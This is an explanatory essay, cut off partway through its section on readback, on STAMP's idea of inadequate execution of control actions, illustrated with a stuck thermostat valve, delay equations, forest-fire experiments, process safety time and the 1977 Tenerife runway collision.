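# Inadequate execution of control actions in STAMP: when a correct command does not take effect

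## What lies between a command and its effect

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and expanded it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The theory treats safety as a control problem. Some person, organization or machine has to keep an activity within safe limits, and an accident means that the control was not good enough. Sometimes the fault is a bad decision, but control can also fail after a good one, because the order gets lost or the equipment that should carry it out jams or acts too late. Leveson calls this second kind of failure inadequate execution of the control action.

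Suppose the thermostat in a home heating system controls a valve that lets hot water into the radiators. When the room reaches the set temperature, the thermostat signals the valve to close. The signal is correct and sent on time, but the valve stays open and the room keeps getting warmer.

In STAMP, the thermostat is the controller, which decides what should happen, and its signal is a control action. The valve is the actuator, which turns the signal into a physical effect, and the heating of the room is the controlled process. The control path, which Leveson earlier called the reference channel, is everything the signal passes through on the way to that process, including the wire and the valve. A thermometer sends the room's temperature back to the thermostat as feedback. The thermostat uses this feedback to update its process model, an internal record of the state of the room. Leveson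 notes that a thermostat's model may hold just the current temperature and the setpoint, plus perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes. Air traffic control requires a far larger model.

Control paths can be long, even when a first diagram shows them as one arrow. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards before an accident, traces a flight command to a remotely piloted aircraft. The command starts at a button on the pilot's console. An embedded system encodes it in a digital packet, which then goes through a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite to a receiver on the aircraft.

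Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out what state the process is in. The thermostat with the stuck valve still has its goal, model and thermometer, but it can no longer affect the room's temperature.

### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

Older accident models describe an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Engineers then look for a way to break the chain, such as a better coating or a stronger wall. STAMP starts from a safety constraint, a condition that the system's behavior must satisfy for the system to stay safe. Its central claim is that safety depends on enforcing such constraints in a system's design and throughout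 its operation, and that an accident shows they were inadequately enforced. Investigators therefore have to find out which constraint the system violated and why the controls did not enforce it.

The difference between a failure of decision and a failure of execution matters most when nothing has broken. Leveson recounts an accident at a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor. It had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every component met its specification, but the software lacked a constraint that cooling water must flow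 whenever catalyst enters the reactor. This was a failure of decision rather than execution, since the valves stayed exactly where the computer left them.

Leveson separates safety from reliability. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens and closes without knowing where it will be installed, but can't judge whether it is safe without knowing how the rest of the plant responds when it sticks.

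As a general statement about accidents, STAMP's central claim is closer to a definition than a discovery, because any loss can be taken as proof that some constraint went unenforced. Leveson and Thomas describe STAMP as "a model or set of assumptions about how accidents occur." Its value has to come from what it leads people to look for, including commands that have no effect.

Some constraints can be enforced without a command. Old railway semaphores had weights that pulled the arm down to the stop position if the cable broke, so a failure of the control path left the signal safe. Engineers call this a passive control. The thermostat is an active control, which means something has to detect the condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before harm occurs. Active controls therefore depend on a control path that can fail. Leveson and Thomas consider passive controls more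 reliable but more restrictive for the designer, and not always feasible in complex systems.

### From the legislature to the machine

Control loops form a hierarchy. In Leveson's general diagram for a regulated industry in the United States, Congress and the state legislatures pass laws and fund agencies. The agencies issue regulations and certificates, while courts, insurers and unions also apply pressure. Company management turns these demands into policy, standards and budgets. Operations managers turn the policy into work instructions, and operators follow them by setting automated equipment, which moves the actuators. Incident reports, audits and hearings carry feedback upward. Everyone between the top and bottom levels controls the level below and is part of the process controlled by the level above.

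In Leveson's model of Ontario's water supply, drawn up after *E. coli* contaminated a town's drinking water, the federal government is responsible for a working public health system, and the province for regulators, codes and the money to run them. At the lowest level, a local utility has to put enough chlorine in the water and measure how much remains. A code about clean water protects nobody until the utility does this. For feedback, a chlorine reading is quick, while laboratory analysis of a sample is slower but more accurate.

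A downward arrow in such a diagram means that somebody has a way to give an order. Leveson and Thomas warn readers not to assume that the order is obeyed. Leveson describes an operations manager whose instructions enforce the safety constraints. The operators ignore them, and the manager may have no channel for finding that out. Like the stuck valve, the operators don't carry out a correct command, but people have reasons for what they do. Leveson's 2004 paper cites studies of nuclear power plants and other tightly regulated workplaces in which operators repeatedly modified their written instructions, often quite rationally, given their workload and the time they had.

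Researchers have started to draw the same diagrams for AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts agents built on large language models among the possible controllers, along with people, teams and ordinary programs. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an AI system may operate exactly as it was trained and still lead to a hazard if the controls around it are poor. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a constraint for the whole system that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Like the Ontario code, this constraint sits near the top of a hierarchy, and somebody or something further down has to carry it out.

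### Four questions about an overheated room

When the room is too hot, four questions narrow down the fault. The first is about the decision and the other three are about its execution. The table compares the heating system with the example Leveson and Thomas use throughout their handbook, a computer that automatically brakes an aircraft after landing.

| Question | Fault in the heating system | Fault in the aircraft's braking |
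|---|---|---|
| Was the decision right? | The thermostat calls for more heat in a warm room | The computer sends no brake command, because a momentary zero reading from the wheels makes the aircraft appear to have stopped |
| Did the command arrive? | A wire has come loose | A wiring error keeps the command from the actuator |
| Did the actuator act? | The valve sticks open | The actuator fails, or responds too slowly |
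| Did the process respond? | The valve closes, but strong sun keeps heating the room | The brakes engage, but the wheels slide on a wet runway and the aircraft does not slow down |

All the rows in a column share the same symptom, but their repairs have nothing in common. A better thermostat will not fix a loose wire, nor will a new valve offset the effect of the sun. In the wet runway case, there may be no defective part to replace.

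*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial for newcomers to the method, makes the same distinction. Analysts search for the causes of unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard because they are missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. They search separately for ways a command could go unexecuted or the level below could fail to follow it properly. An analyst who did only the first search would find nothing wrong with the thermostat.

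Execution can go wrong in less obvious ways than a jam. An actuator may act without a command, as when a faulty hydraulic valve applies an aircraft's brakes during takeoff. It may also act late. Some lag between a command and the first response, called dead time, is normal, but a long enough lag can make a harmless command lethal. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who was in the path of the bomb bay door and had set a mechanical interlock to keep it from closing. While the interlock was set, people in the cockpit commanded the door to close. The command was still pending when the worker released the interlock several hours later, and the door closed and killed the worker.

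The boundary between decision and execution is less firm than it looks in the table. A process model should cover the actuators as well as the process, so a controller that sends a routine signal to a valve known to stick has arguably made a bad decision. The boundary also depends on the level under study. If an operator misjudges a situation and ignores a manager's sound instruction, the event is a failure of execution at the manager's level and a wrong decision at the operator's. Leveson accepts this. When the actuator is itself a controller, the flaws in execution are the flaws any controller can have. Both descriptions are correct, so the analyst has to specify whose command is being followed.

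### Why missing feedback is a different flaw

Leveson's 2004 classification of control flaws lists inadequate or missing feedback separately from wrong decisions and failed execution. The heating system shows why. The thermostat receives the room temperature but not the valve position, so when the room warms, it cannot distinguish a stuck valve from a sunny afternoon. With a position sensor, the valve would still be stuck and hot water would still flow, so the missing sensor cannot have been what held the valve open. But the sensor could have triggered an alarm, allowing somebody to turn the water off by hand. Missing feedback can therefore be a cause of the eventual damage without being a cause of the failed command.

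The two flaws often occur together, and Leveson, drawing on work by Cook, gives a historical reason. Operators of mechanical equipment once stood close enough to feel the vibration, hear the engine and sense the heat. Electromechanical controls let them work from a distance, so designers had to predict what information operators would need and supply it artificially. An operator could now use a control without knowing that it had had no effect. A designer who had not foreseen that a valve might stick was also unlikely to have provided an indicator for it.

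The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979 combined both flaws. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the American nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, a pump that supplied cooling water stopped and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. It should have closed when the pressure returned to normal, but it stuck open without the operators knowing, and water and steam kept escaping from the reactor. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the lack of a position indicator for this valve among the root causes, and comments that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for one. Leveson makes the same point about the wiring, which showed only that power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved. (Leveson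 describes operators commanding a valve to open, but the valve at Three Mile Island opened properly and then failed to close.) In terms of the four questions, closing was the right action and the actuator did not perform it. The poor instrumentation then kept the operators from discovering and correcting the failure.

Bad feedback can also destroy a system that executes every command correctly. As NASA's Mars Polar Lander descended toward the planet, its legs unfolded and their sensors falsely signaled touchdown. The software then commanded the descent engines to shut down about 40 meters above the surface, and the spacecraft was lost when they did.

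A command that fails to take effect can lead the controller to make a wrong decision later. Leveson and Thomas call it a common design error for a controller to assume that its earlier commands have worked, especially where no feedback could show otherwise. Flight control software might command the elevator, the hinged surface on an aircraft's tail, to move by a certain number of degrees, and then update its process model as though the elevator had moved. In their braking example, the computer sends a brake command that has no effect, registers the aircraft as already braking, and so does not send the command again when it is needed. An investigator who starts from the missing second command will find that wrong decision, but would need a record of what the brakes actually did to find the earlier failed execution.

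## How delay defeats a correct command

A command can reach a working actuator and still take effect too late. The bomb bay door that closed hours after the cockpit's command was an extreme case. Most lags are ordinary and permanent, and a controller has to work despite them. STAMP borrows its terms for them from control theory, which classifies delays by where in the loop they arise.

Dead time, the wait for a first response, includes the few seconds before the radiator valve starts to move. The process itself may then be slow. A cold room might take half an hour to warm once hot water is flowing. Engineers express this slowness as a time constant, the time a simple process takes to complete about 63 percent of its response to a sudden change. Feedback delay occurs on the return path. If the thermometer takes a reading only every five minutes, the thermostat may be acting on a temperature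 that is five minutes old.

These delays require different predictions. Leveson, drawing on the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, explains that dead time and time constants require a controller to predict when an action will be needed. For example, the heating has to come on before anybody gets up. Feedback delay requires the controller to predict when an earlier action has taken effect and when the resources it used will be free again. A fire chief who hears from the crews once an hour has to guess which of them have already finished.

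Brehmer and Elg point out in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* that all delays appear as a wait between a decision and news of its result, so it takes some effort to tell which one is present. Often a controller can't observe a delay and has to infer it. Designers of aircraft collision warnings, for instance, have to allow for the time both the pilot and the aircraft take to respond.

### A correction that arrives late

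A short equation shows how much damage delay can do when every command is right. Let x be the error, meaning how far the process is from where it should be, and suppose the controller corrects in proportion to the error. The constant k is the strength of the correction. With k = 0.5 per second, the controller removes the error at a rate of half its current size per second, and without any delay the error fades smoothly to zero. Now let each correction take effect d seconds late:

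dx/dt = −k x(t − d)

Each command still has the right direction and size for the error that prompted it, but the process is now responding to an error that existed d seconds ago.

What happens next depends on the product of k and d. If the error has been steady for a while, the process will move by k × d times that error before any command reflects the improvement. If the product is 2, the controller orders twice the necessary correction before the improvement affects its commands.

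*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the thresholds for k × d. If k × d is at most 1/e (about 0.37), a steady initial error shrinks to zero without overshoot. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the error swings across zero, but the swings die out. Above π/2, the swings grow without limit.

Both thresholds come from substituting x = e^(λt) into the equation, which gives λ = −k e^(−λd). For smooth decay, λ must be a negative real number, −s, so k × d = sd × e^(−sd). The right-hand side peaks at 1/e, when sd = 1, so smooth decay is impossible if k × d is larger than 1/e. A steady swing requires k × d = π/2, and each full cycle then lasts four times the delay, as *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) also finds.

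The table covers three delays with k = 0.5 per second. The error starts at 1, and time runs from the moment the first correction takes effect.

| Delay d | k × d | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.25 | Shrinks without overshoot; about 0.26 is left after 2 seconds |
| 1 second | 0.5 | Reaches zero after about 2.7 seconds, overshoots to −0.04, then settles |
| 4 seconds | 2 | Reaches zero after 2 seconds, carries on to −1.5 at 6 seconds, swings back to +2.1 at about 13.6 seconds, and keeps growing |

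With a four-second delay, the error reaches zero after two seconds. But the commands taking effect at that point were issued before the error began to shrink, so they push just as hard as before. By the fourth second, the process is as far off in the other direction as it was at the start. The push begins to weaken only then, and it doesn't reverse until the sixth second.

A controller can avoid overshoot by correcting more gently. For a four-second delay, k must fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. That is the fastest setting without overshoot, but the error still takes about four seconds to shrink by a factor of 2.7, compared with two seconds at the original k with no delay.

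In the equation, a four-second delay has the same effect whether it holds up the command or the measurement. The equation does not describe a time constant, which spreads a response out instead of postponing it. A pure delay is more dangerous than a time constant. If a single time constant were the only lag in this loop, the process might overshoot, but the swings would always die out.

### Fire chiefs in the laboratory

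Engineers can measure k and d and do the arithmetic, but most people who control something have to cope with delays by feel, and the delays are often long. Brehmer (1989) notes in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* that in some industrial processes the effects of an action may not show for hours. Brehmer's research group studied how people manage such delays by putting them in charge of fighting a simulated forest fire.

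The participant sees a map of 18 by 18 squares with a base in the middle and eight firefighting units. A square turns red when it catches fire, and the fire spreads with the wind. The participant sends units to particular squares, but the units need time to travel, get ready and put the fire out. If the participant sends only enough units for the fire on the screen, there will therefore be too few for the fire they meet.

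In the early experiments, people soon learned to cope with travel and extinction times by responding quickly and with many units. They had considerable trouble with dead time and with late reports from the units. Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done* (2004), suggest that this is because people can watch a unit move across the map but have to infer the other delays. The experiments left unclear whether people had learned how long things took or were just sending every unit they had.

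In the experiment, ten students each fought 28 fires. Eight fires were close enough to the base that a single unit, sent at once, could put each one out. Another eight were so far away that each would cover four squares by the time help arrived. The other twelve were included to keep the students from guessing the pattern. On average, the students sent 3.2 units to each close fire and 4.2 to each distant one, so they had noticed a difference, but they sent about three times as many units as needed to the close fires. The distant fires burned 5.7 squares on average, although correct orders from the starting positions would have held the loss to four.

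The students had also learned to use the first 40 seconds of each trial, before the fire started, to spread nearly all their units across the map. This made the fires more alike and meant the students did not have to work out how many units a distant fire would need.

A second experiment, with 40 other students and 20 fires each, banned the trick by not letting anyone move a unit until a fire had started. The students now sent as many units to close fires as to distant ones. By the last block of trials they were sending 2.5 units in the first time step, up from 1.6; 2.5 happens to be the average of the two right answers, one and four. The more successful half of the group sent more units, sooner, to both kinds of fire, but had not learned to distinguish them any better.

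The fire reached the base in 11 percent of trials in the second experiment, against 0.7 percent in the first. Brehmer and Nählinder also compare the average area burned in the final trials, which was about 2 squares in the first experiment and between 34 and 38 in the second (the paper gives both figures). This comparison is weaker evidence because they counted a lost base as the loss of all 324 squares in the second experiment but left such trials out in the first. At the second experiment's overall rate of lost bases, this convention alone would add about 34 squares to the average. The rate of lost bases is better evidence that moving early helped, but the simulation also ran twice as fast in the second experiment, which may have contributed to both differences.

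A year later, Brehmer and Elg tested whether people fall back on whatever has usually worked. Fire chiefs had told Brehmer that most fires are alike and need little thought, but that a few, which some put at 5 percent, are very difficult. Brehmer and Elg trained 46 students on 60 fires that needed either one unit or two. For one group, 80 percent of the fires needed two units, and for the other, 80 percent needed one. The students then faced 30 test fires, half of each kind, with no feedback.

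Students who were used to two-unit fires sent two units to 49 percent of the test fires that needed only one, and sent too few to just 8 percent of those that needed two. Brehmer and Elg call this strategy "better safe than sorry". The label fits the other group less well, because it sent too many units to 16 percent of the small fires and too few to 27 percent of the larger ones. Both groups had learned something about the delays, but habit still influenced their decisions.

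These were students with at most a few hours' practice, and Brehmer and Nählinder note that they may have been able to learn the exact times but did not bother. They had little reason to, because an extra fire crew costs money but does not make the fire worse. In the delayed-correction equation, by contrast, too much correction is as harmful as too little, and responding fast and massively means choosing a large k. The fire chiefs' rule is therefore sound only where excess is harmless, as in cooling an overheated room with every fan in the house, and not in steering a skidding car.

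### The time budget

Not every safety action is a continuous correction. A shutdown or an emergency stop happens once, and what matters then is whether it happens soon enough. The time budget is the interval between the start of a danger and the harm, and everything has to fit inside it:

detection + decision + transmission + actuation + process response < time to harm

Suppose the cooling of a chemical reactor fails and the pressure will reach a dangerous level 90 seconds later. The sensors take 10 seconds to register the rise, the operator takes 60 to understand the alarm and choose the right response, and the signal takes 1 to reach the relief valve. The valve takes 15 seconds to open fully, and the pressure keeps rising for another 20. These delays total 106 seconds, so the vessel is lost even though the operator chose correctly and the valve worked.

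The sum has to use the worst plausible value for each term, because an operator who usually decides in 30 seconds but sometimes takes 60 will sometimes lose the vessel. The deadline is also measured from when the cooling fails, not from when the alarm sounds, so even a prompt response to a late alarm can miss it. The time scale ranges from milliseconds in a car's electronics to days for withdrawing a faulty AI model and years for passing a law.

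In the process industries, the right-hand side of the inequality is called process safety time. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in that sector, defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its ordinary control system to the hazardous event that will follow if the safety function does not act. It is a property of the plant, so a better valve does not change it. A common rule of thumb is that the safety function should finish within half of this time, which would be 45 seconds for the reactor, leaving the rest as a margin.

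Carmakers use a similar quantity. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The 2018 edition splits the response time into the time to detect the fault and the time to react to it, which together must fit within the interval. For a steering or brake fault, the interval can be far too short for the driver to take any part in the response.

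Under both definitions, the interval runs from a failure or fault to the hazardous event, which may come slightly before anyone is hurt. If a pedestrian steps into the road in front of a car with no faults, the fault-tolerant time interval does not apply, but the inequality still does.

### Ways to gain time and what they cost

One remedy is to act on a prediction. A controller can keep a tally of the commands it has issued that have not yet taken effect, and order only the correction that will still be needed once they have. In the equation, this removes the instability. Even with the four-second delay, once the first correction takes effect, the error falls smoothly at the same rate as it would without the delay. The response to a new disturbance still takes four seconds to have any effect. The tally also depends on an accurate process model, because a controller that counts a lost command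 as pending will hold back a correction that is needed. The students who spread out their units before the fire also acted on a prediction, though a vaguer one, since they knew that a fire would come but not where. Cities do the same when they place fire stations so that a crew can reach any building within a set number of minutes, although this means crews spend much of their time waiting.

Another option is to let a machine act without operator approval. An automatic trip cuts the decision time from 60 seconds to one and the reactor's total delay from 106 seconds to 47, which fits the budget but just misses the rule of thumb. However, the operator no longer has a chance to catch a false alarm before the shutdown. A needless shutdown is usually only expensive, but an engine shutdown triggered by a false touchdown signal most probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Designers can require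 several readings to agree before the machine acts, though each extra reading uses up some of the time that automation saved.

Engineers can also lengthen the time to harm by using smaller batches, lower speeds or a larger reserve of coolant. Unlike a faster valve, these changes help with failures nobody anticipated, but they reduce the plant's output even when nothing goes wrong. Slowing the correction, by contrast, prevents overshoot but lengthens the process response, which may then exceed the time budget. A system with a long delay and a short budget can be impossible to control safely until someone changes the process itself.

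Leveson writes that organizations commonly deal with time lags by delegating control to lower levels, which get their information sooner. In a hospital, a doctor might set a treatment plan once a day, a nurse might adjust it every few hours, and an aide might watch the patient from minute to minute. If every adjustment had to wait for the doctor, many would come too late. Leveson applies the same reasoning to technical standards, which can take years to write or change. When technology changes quickly, people at lower levels may have to add to the rules they receive or adapt them to the situation.

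An upper level that delegates still relies on the slow channel from the top. It has to decide what matters and make that clear to everyone below before the emergency, and it needs feedback on whether they are doing it. Leveson notes that accident reports attributed several aerospace losses partly to a badly managed move from "oversight" to "insight", in which managers prescribed less and left more to the levels below.

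It also puts more controllers in charge of neighboring or overlapping parts of a process. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry by the psychologist Jacques Leplat, who found that 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where several groups were active at once, although these areas were only a small part of the total. At one plant, the signal showing transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working. It stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it, although both were close enough to the problem to act quickly.

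## Tenerife, 1977: misunderstood radio messages on a runway

Shortly before 17:07 on March 27, 1977, a Boeing 747 of the Dutch airline KLM, moving at take-off speed, hit a Pan Am 747 on the runway at Los Rodeos airport, on the Spanish island of Tenerife. Both crews were sharing one radio frequency with the controller. The collision killed all 248 people on the KLM aircraft and 335 of the 396 on the Pan Am aircraft. With 583 deaths, it remains the deadliest accident in aviation history, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*.

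The controller had not cleared the KLM crew to take off and, 27 seconds before the impact, finished telling them to stand by. The radios worked, but the aircraft kept accelerating.

### Face to face in the cloud

Both aircraft had been on their way to Las Palmas, on a neighboring island, when a bomb closed the airport there. So many diverted flights were parked at Los Rodeos that they blocked the taxiway, and the controller had to send both 747s along the runway. The KLM crew taxied to the far end and turned around to take off in the opposite direction. The Pan Am crew followed, with orders to leave by the third exit on the left. The two aircraft then faced each other on a runway 3,400 meters long and 45 meters wide.

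The two crews could not see each other's planes, and the controller could see neither plane. Spain completed its official report in October 1978. The full Spanish text, *Accidente ocurrido el 27 de marzo de 1977*, from Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), lists runway visibility of two to three kilometers at 16:50, 300 meters at 17:02 and one kilometer at 17:10. Low cloud was blowing across the airfield, so conditions could change within moments. The runway's centerline lights were out of service.

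The Pan Am crew missed their exit. They were unsure at first whether the controller had said "first" or "third", so they asked again, and the controller counted "one, two, three". They identified the first two exits but passed the third, perhaps because it was awkward to use. *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977*, a summary of the accident, notes that the third exit would have required a left turn of 150 degrees. Investigators found the Pan Am wreckage about 1,385 meters from the end of the runway where KLM had started.

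### The last minute, message by message

The times below come from CIAIAC's reading of the KLM voice and flight data recorders, which places the impact at about 17:06:49. The time in the FAA account is a second and a half earlier, but that was when the captain made his last exclamation.

| Time | Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17:05:45 | 64 | KLM's copilot reports ready and asks for a clearance |
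| 17:05:53 | 56 | The controller starts to read out the route clearance |
| 17:06:10 | 39 | The copilot starts to repeat it |
| 17:06:11 | 38 | The KLM crew releases the brakes |
| 17:06:18 | 31 | The copilot finishes, and the controller answers "Okay" |
| 17:06:19 | 30 | A whistle starts in the KLM cockpit |
| 17:06:20 | 29 | The controller tells KLM to stand by |
| 17:06:22 | 27 | The whistle stops |
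| 17:06:25 | 24 | The controller asks Pan Am to report when off the runway |
| 17:06:32 | 17 | KLM's flight engineer asks whether Pan Am is clear |
| 17:06:36 | 13 | The captain answers yes |
| 17:06:43 | 6 | KLM reaches the speed beyond which it should no longer try to stop |

An airliner needs two permissions to leave. The air traffic control (ATC) clearance gives the route to fly after take-off, and the take-off clearance allows the aircraft to start rolling. The KLM crew had neither when they lined up on the runway. NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes* identifies them as Captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, copilot Klaas Meurs and flight engineer Willem Schreuder. The captain moved the throttles slightly forward, and the copilot objected that they had no ATC clearance. The captain said he knew and told him to ask for it. The copilot then radioed that they were "ready for take-off" and waiting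 for their ATC clearance. Dutch investigators read this as a request for both permissions.

The controller granted only the route, which ran to a radio beacon, up to an assigned height and then onto a new heading, with a "right turn after take-off". These instructions applied once the aircraft was airborne and did not permit the crew to take off. But the captain said "yes" in the cockpit just before the controller had finished, and less than four seconds later the brakes were off. He seems to have taken the message as an answer to both requests, for the route and for take-off.

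The copilot was still repeating the route as the aircraft began to move, and ended with "We are now at take-off". The last words are indistinct on the recording, and the Dutch investigators thought they might have been "We are, eh, taking off". The copilot was probably reporting that the takeoff had started. The controller understood that the aircraft was in position and waiting, and later remembered hearing the word "position", which is not on the tape. It was an easy mistake, and hardly anybody realized that the aircraft was taking off when the Spanish, American and Dutch teams first played the tower recording together. Such misunderstandings were not rare. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) cites a study of 6,527 reports from pilots and controllers, 529 of which involved ambiguous wording.

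The controller answered "Okay", paused, and then added "stand by for take-off, I will call you". He believed the KLM aircraft was stationary, but its crew were already rolling and could take the "Okay" as confirmation that they were right to go. The pause, which the Dutch investigators put at about two seconds, made the Pan Am crew think the controller had finished. They were afraid that KLM would take the exchange as permission to leave, so they immediately called that they were "still taxiing down the runway", and spoke over the order to stand by.

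### Why nobody noticed the blocked messages

Aircraft radios send speech by varying the strength of a steady radio wave, and the receiver turns these variations back into sound. When two people transmit at once, their waves add together. The two transmitters never have exactly the same frequency, so the waves drift in and out of step. Their combined strength rises and falls at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies, which the receiver turns into a tone. KLM had changed to 119.7 megahertz, where a mismatch of ten parts per million would produce a whistle of about 1,200 hertz, in the middle of the range of speech. The two voices overlap, and the whistle can drown out both.

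The people talking don't hear the interference, because an aircraft radio cannot receive while it transmits, and a controller's own signal drowns out anything weaker on the same frequency. The Pan Am crew heard only the end of the controller's "Okay" before they spoke. The controller must have heard the end of their call, which included their flight number, because the tower addressed its next message to them. But neither the crew nor the controller had any sign that a third party had missed something.

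Only the KLM crew were listening, so only they could hear the clash. On their recorder the whistle lasts 2.7 seconds and covers the whole of "stand by for take-off, I will call you". (CIAIAC gives 3.7 seconds elsewhere in the report.) A listener who hears a whistle knows that somebody has spoken, but not what was lost or whether it mattered. The usual remedy is to ask for a repeat, but the KLM pilots were busy with a take-off. According to the Dutch investigators, the controller had no reason for alarm, so he did not ask KLM to confirm the order to stand by.

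The next exchange came through clearly. The controller asked Pan Am to report when the runway was clear, and the crew replied that they would. KLM's flight engineer realized that Pan Am might still be on the runway and asked the captain, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither the copilot nor the flight engineer objected again.

The US Air Line Pilots Association examined why the pilots missed an exchange that the flight engineer caught in its human factors study, *Aircraft Accident Report*. It did the study because the accident happened under Spanish jurisdiction, so the US safety board could not issue a report, according to The Airline Pilots Forum and Resource's *KLM Pan Am Disaster*. In passages quoted in the Vietnamese encyclopedia article *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, the association points out that both pilots, unlike the flight engineer,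 had heavy demands on their attention as visibility worsened. It also notes that the controller had been calling the American aircraft "Clipper" but this time called it "Papa Alpha". The explanation is plausible, although no recording can show what the pilots were attending to.

### Spain blames the captain, the Netherlands the radio

*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) gives the conclusions of Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation in English. The "fundamental cause" was that the KLM captain took off without clearance, did not obey the order to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and assured the flight engineer that Pan Am had left. The report lists the simultaneous transmissions, "inadequate language" and the captain's growing tension only as contributing factors. He was tense because the weather was getting worse and, under new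 Dutch rules on working hours, a long delay could force him to break off the trip.

The Dutch investigators agreed that the aircraft had taken off without clearance, but disagreed about why. In the English version reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they concluded that a misunderstanding with the tower had led the crew to take off "in the absolute conviction that this clearance had been obtained". They found no serious error by anyone, only less than optimal performance.

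Much of the disagreement is about whether the crew could make out the order to stand by. The Spanish investigators thought the whistle made the order less clear but still intelligible. The Dutch held that it had prevented both messages from getting through, and argued that the crew would otherwise have stopped. Neither argument is conclusive. Technicians had partly removed noise and echoes from the KLM tape before the investigators studied it, so the investigators may have been able to hear words that the crew could not. But a crew can fail to take in an audible message, as the pilots apparently did a few seconds later, so the order was not necessarily drowned out just because they kept going. If they could not make it out, Spain's charge of disobedience fails, although the charge of leaving without clearance stands.

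The Spanish and Dutch also disagreed about the copilot's request. The Spanish concluded that nobody had asked the controller for take-off clearance. The Dutch surveyed usage around the world and found that crews commonly said "ready for take-off" to request it, and they found no standard wording for such a request in the international manuals of the time. This makes it more reasonable that the captain expected an answer to both requests, but the route clearance he received still didn't permit take-off.

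The Spanish investigators considered the missed exit not very relevant, since Pan Am never reported that it had left the runway and twice indicated that it had not. The Dutch made performance calculations and had a 747 taxi through a comparable turn. They concluded that a fatal collision would almost certainly not have happened if Pan Am had taken the third exit. Both can be right, because the missed exit left Pan Am in KLM's path but gave KLM no reason to think the runway was empty.

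### Was this a garbled command?

In STAMP's terms, the safety constraint was that no aircraft may start its take-off while another is on the runway. The controller enforced it by withholding take-off clearance, and the KLM crew were the actuator. The crew were also controllers, with their own process model of the runway ahead.

The whistle alone cannot explain the accident, because the crew released the brakes more than eight seconds before it began. They also released them before the copilot said "at take-off" and before the controller said "Okay", so only the route clearance could have prompted them to go. That message arrived in good time, and the copilot repeated it almost completely, but the captain took it as permission to take off, which it did not give. Starting the take-off was therefore a wrong decision by the captain, even though from the tower it looked like an actuator moving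 without a command.

The captain probably did not knowingly take off without permission. Half a minute earlier, he had waited when the copilot pointed out the missing clearance, and he later had no doubt that Pan Am had left the runway. CIAIAC suggests that his certainty may have come from his more than ten years as an instructor, because in simulated flights the instructor usually issues the take-off clearance, if anybody does. The copilot might have been reluctant to object a second time, since he had only 95 hours on the 747 and this captain had certified him to fly it.

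The failure to stop fits the idea of inadequate execution better. The "stand by" message ended 27 seconds before the collision. According to the Dutch investigators, the flight data show that the crew could still have stopped safely about 14 seconds later, when the captain answered the flight engineer. The order therefore came in time, and if the whistle drowned it out, the control path failed. But the controller gave that order believing the KLM aircraft was standing still, and with an accurate process model would have told the crew to stop at once. Better feedback, such as the ground radar that the Dutch investigators recommended for poor visibility, could have corrected that belief.

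The Spanish investigators listed the captain's conduct first among the causes, but their recommendations were mostly about wording. They asked for strict compliance with clearances, for standard and unambiguous language, and for controllers to leave the word "take-off" out of the route clearance. The last recommendation later became part of the international rules.

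## Readback and closed-loop communication, 1977 to 2026

To guard against misheard instructions, pilots repeat what the air traffic controller has said (the readback), and the controller listens for mistakes in the repetition (the hearback). This routine did not prevent the collision at Tenerife, where KLM's copilot read back the route clearance almost completely while the captain began an unauthorized take-off. International rules now specify which instructions pilots must read back and when pilots and controllers may say "take-off".

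In STAMP's terms, a readback is early feedback. Before the receiver has finished acting on a command, the sender can use the readback to check whether the command came through the control path intact.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a controller wants an aircraft to descend to 12,000 feet.

1. The controller gives the aircraft's call sign and then the instruction, "descend and maintain one two thousand".
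2. The pilot repeats the altitude and adds the call sign.
3. The controller compares the readback with the instruction.
4. If they differ, the controller gives the altitude again and the pilot repeats it again. If they match, the controller usually moves on without comment.

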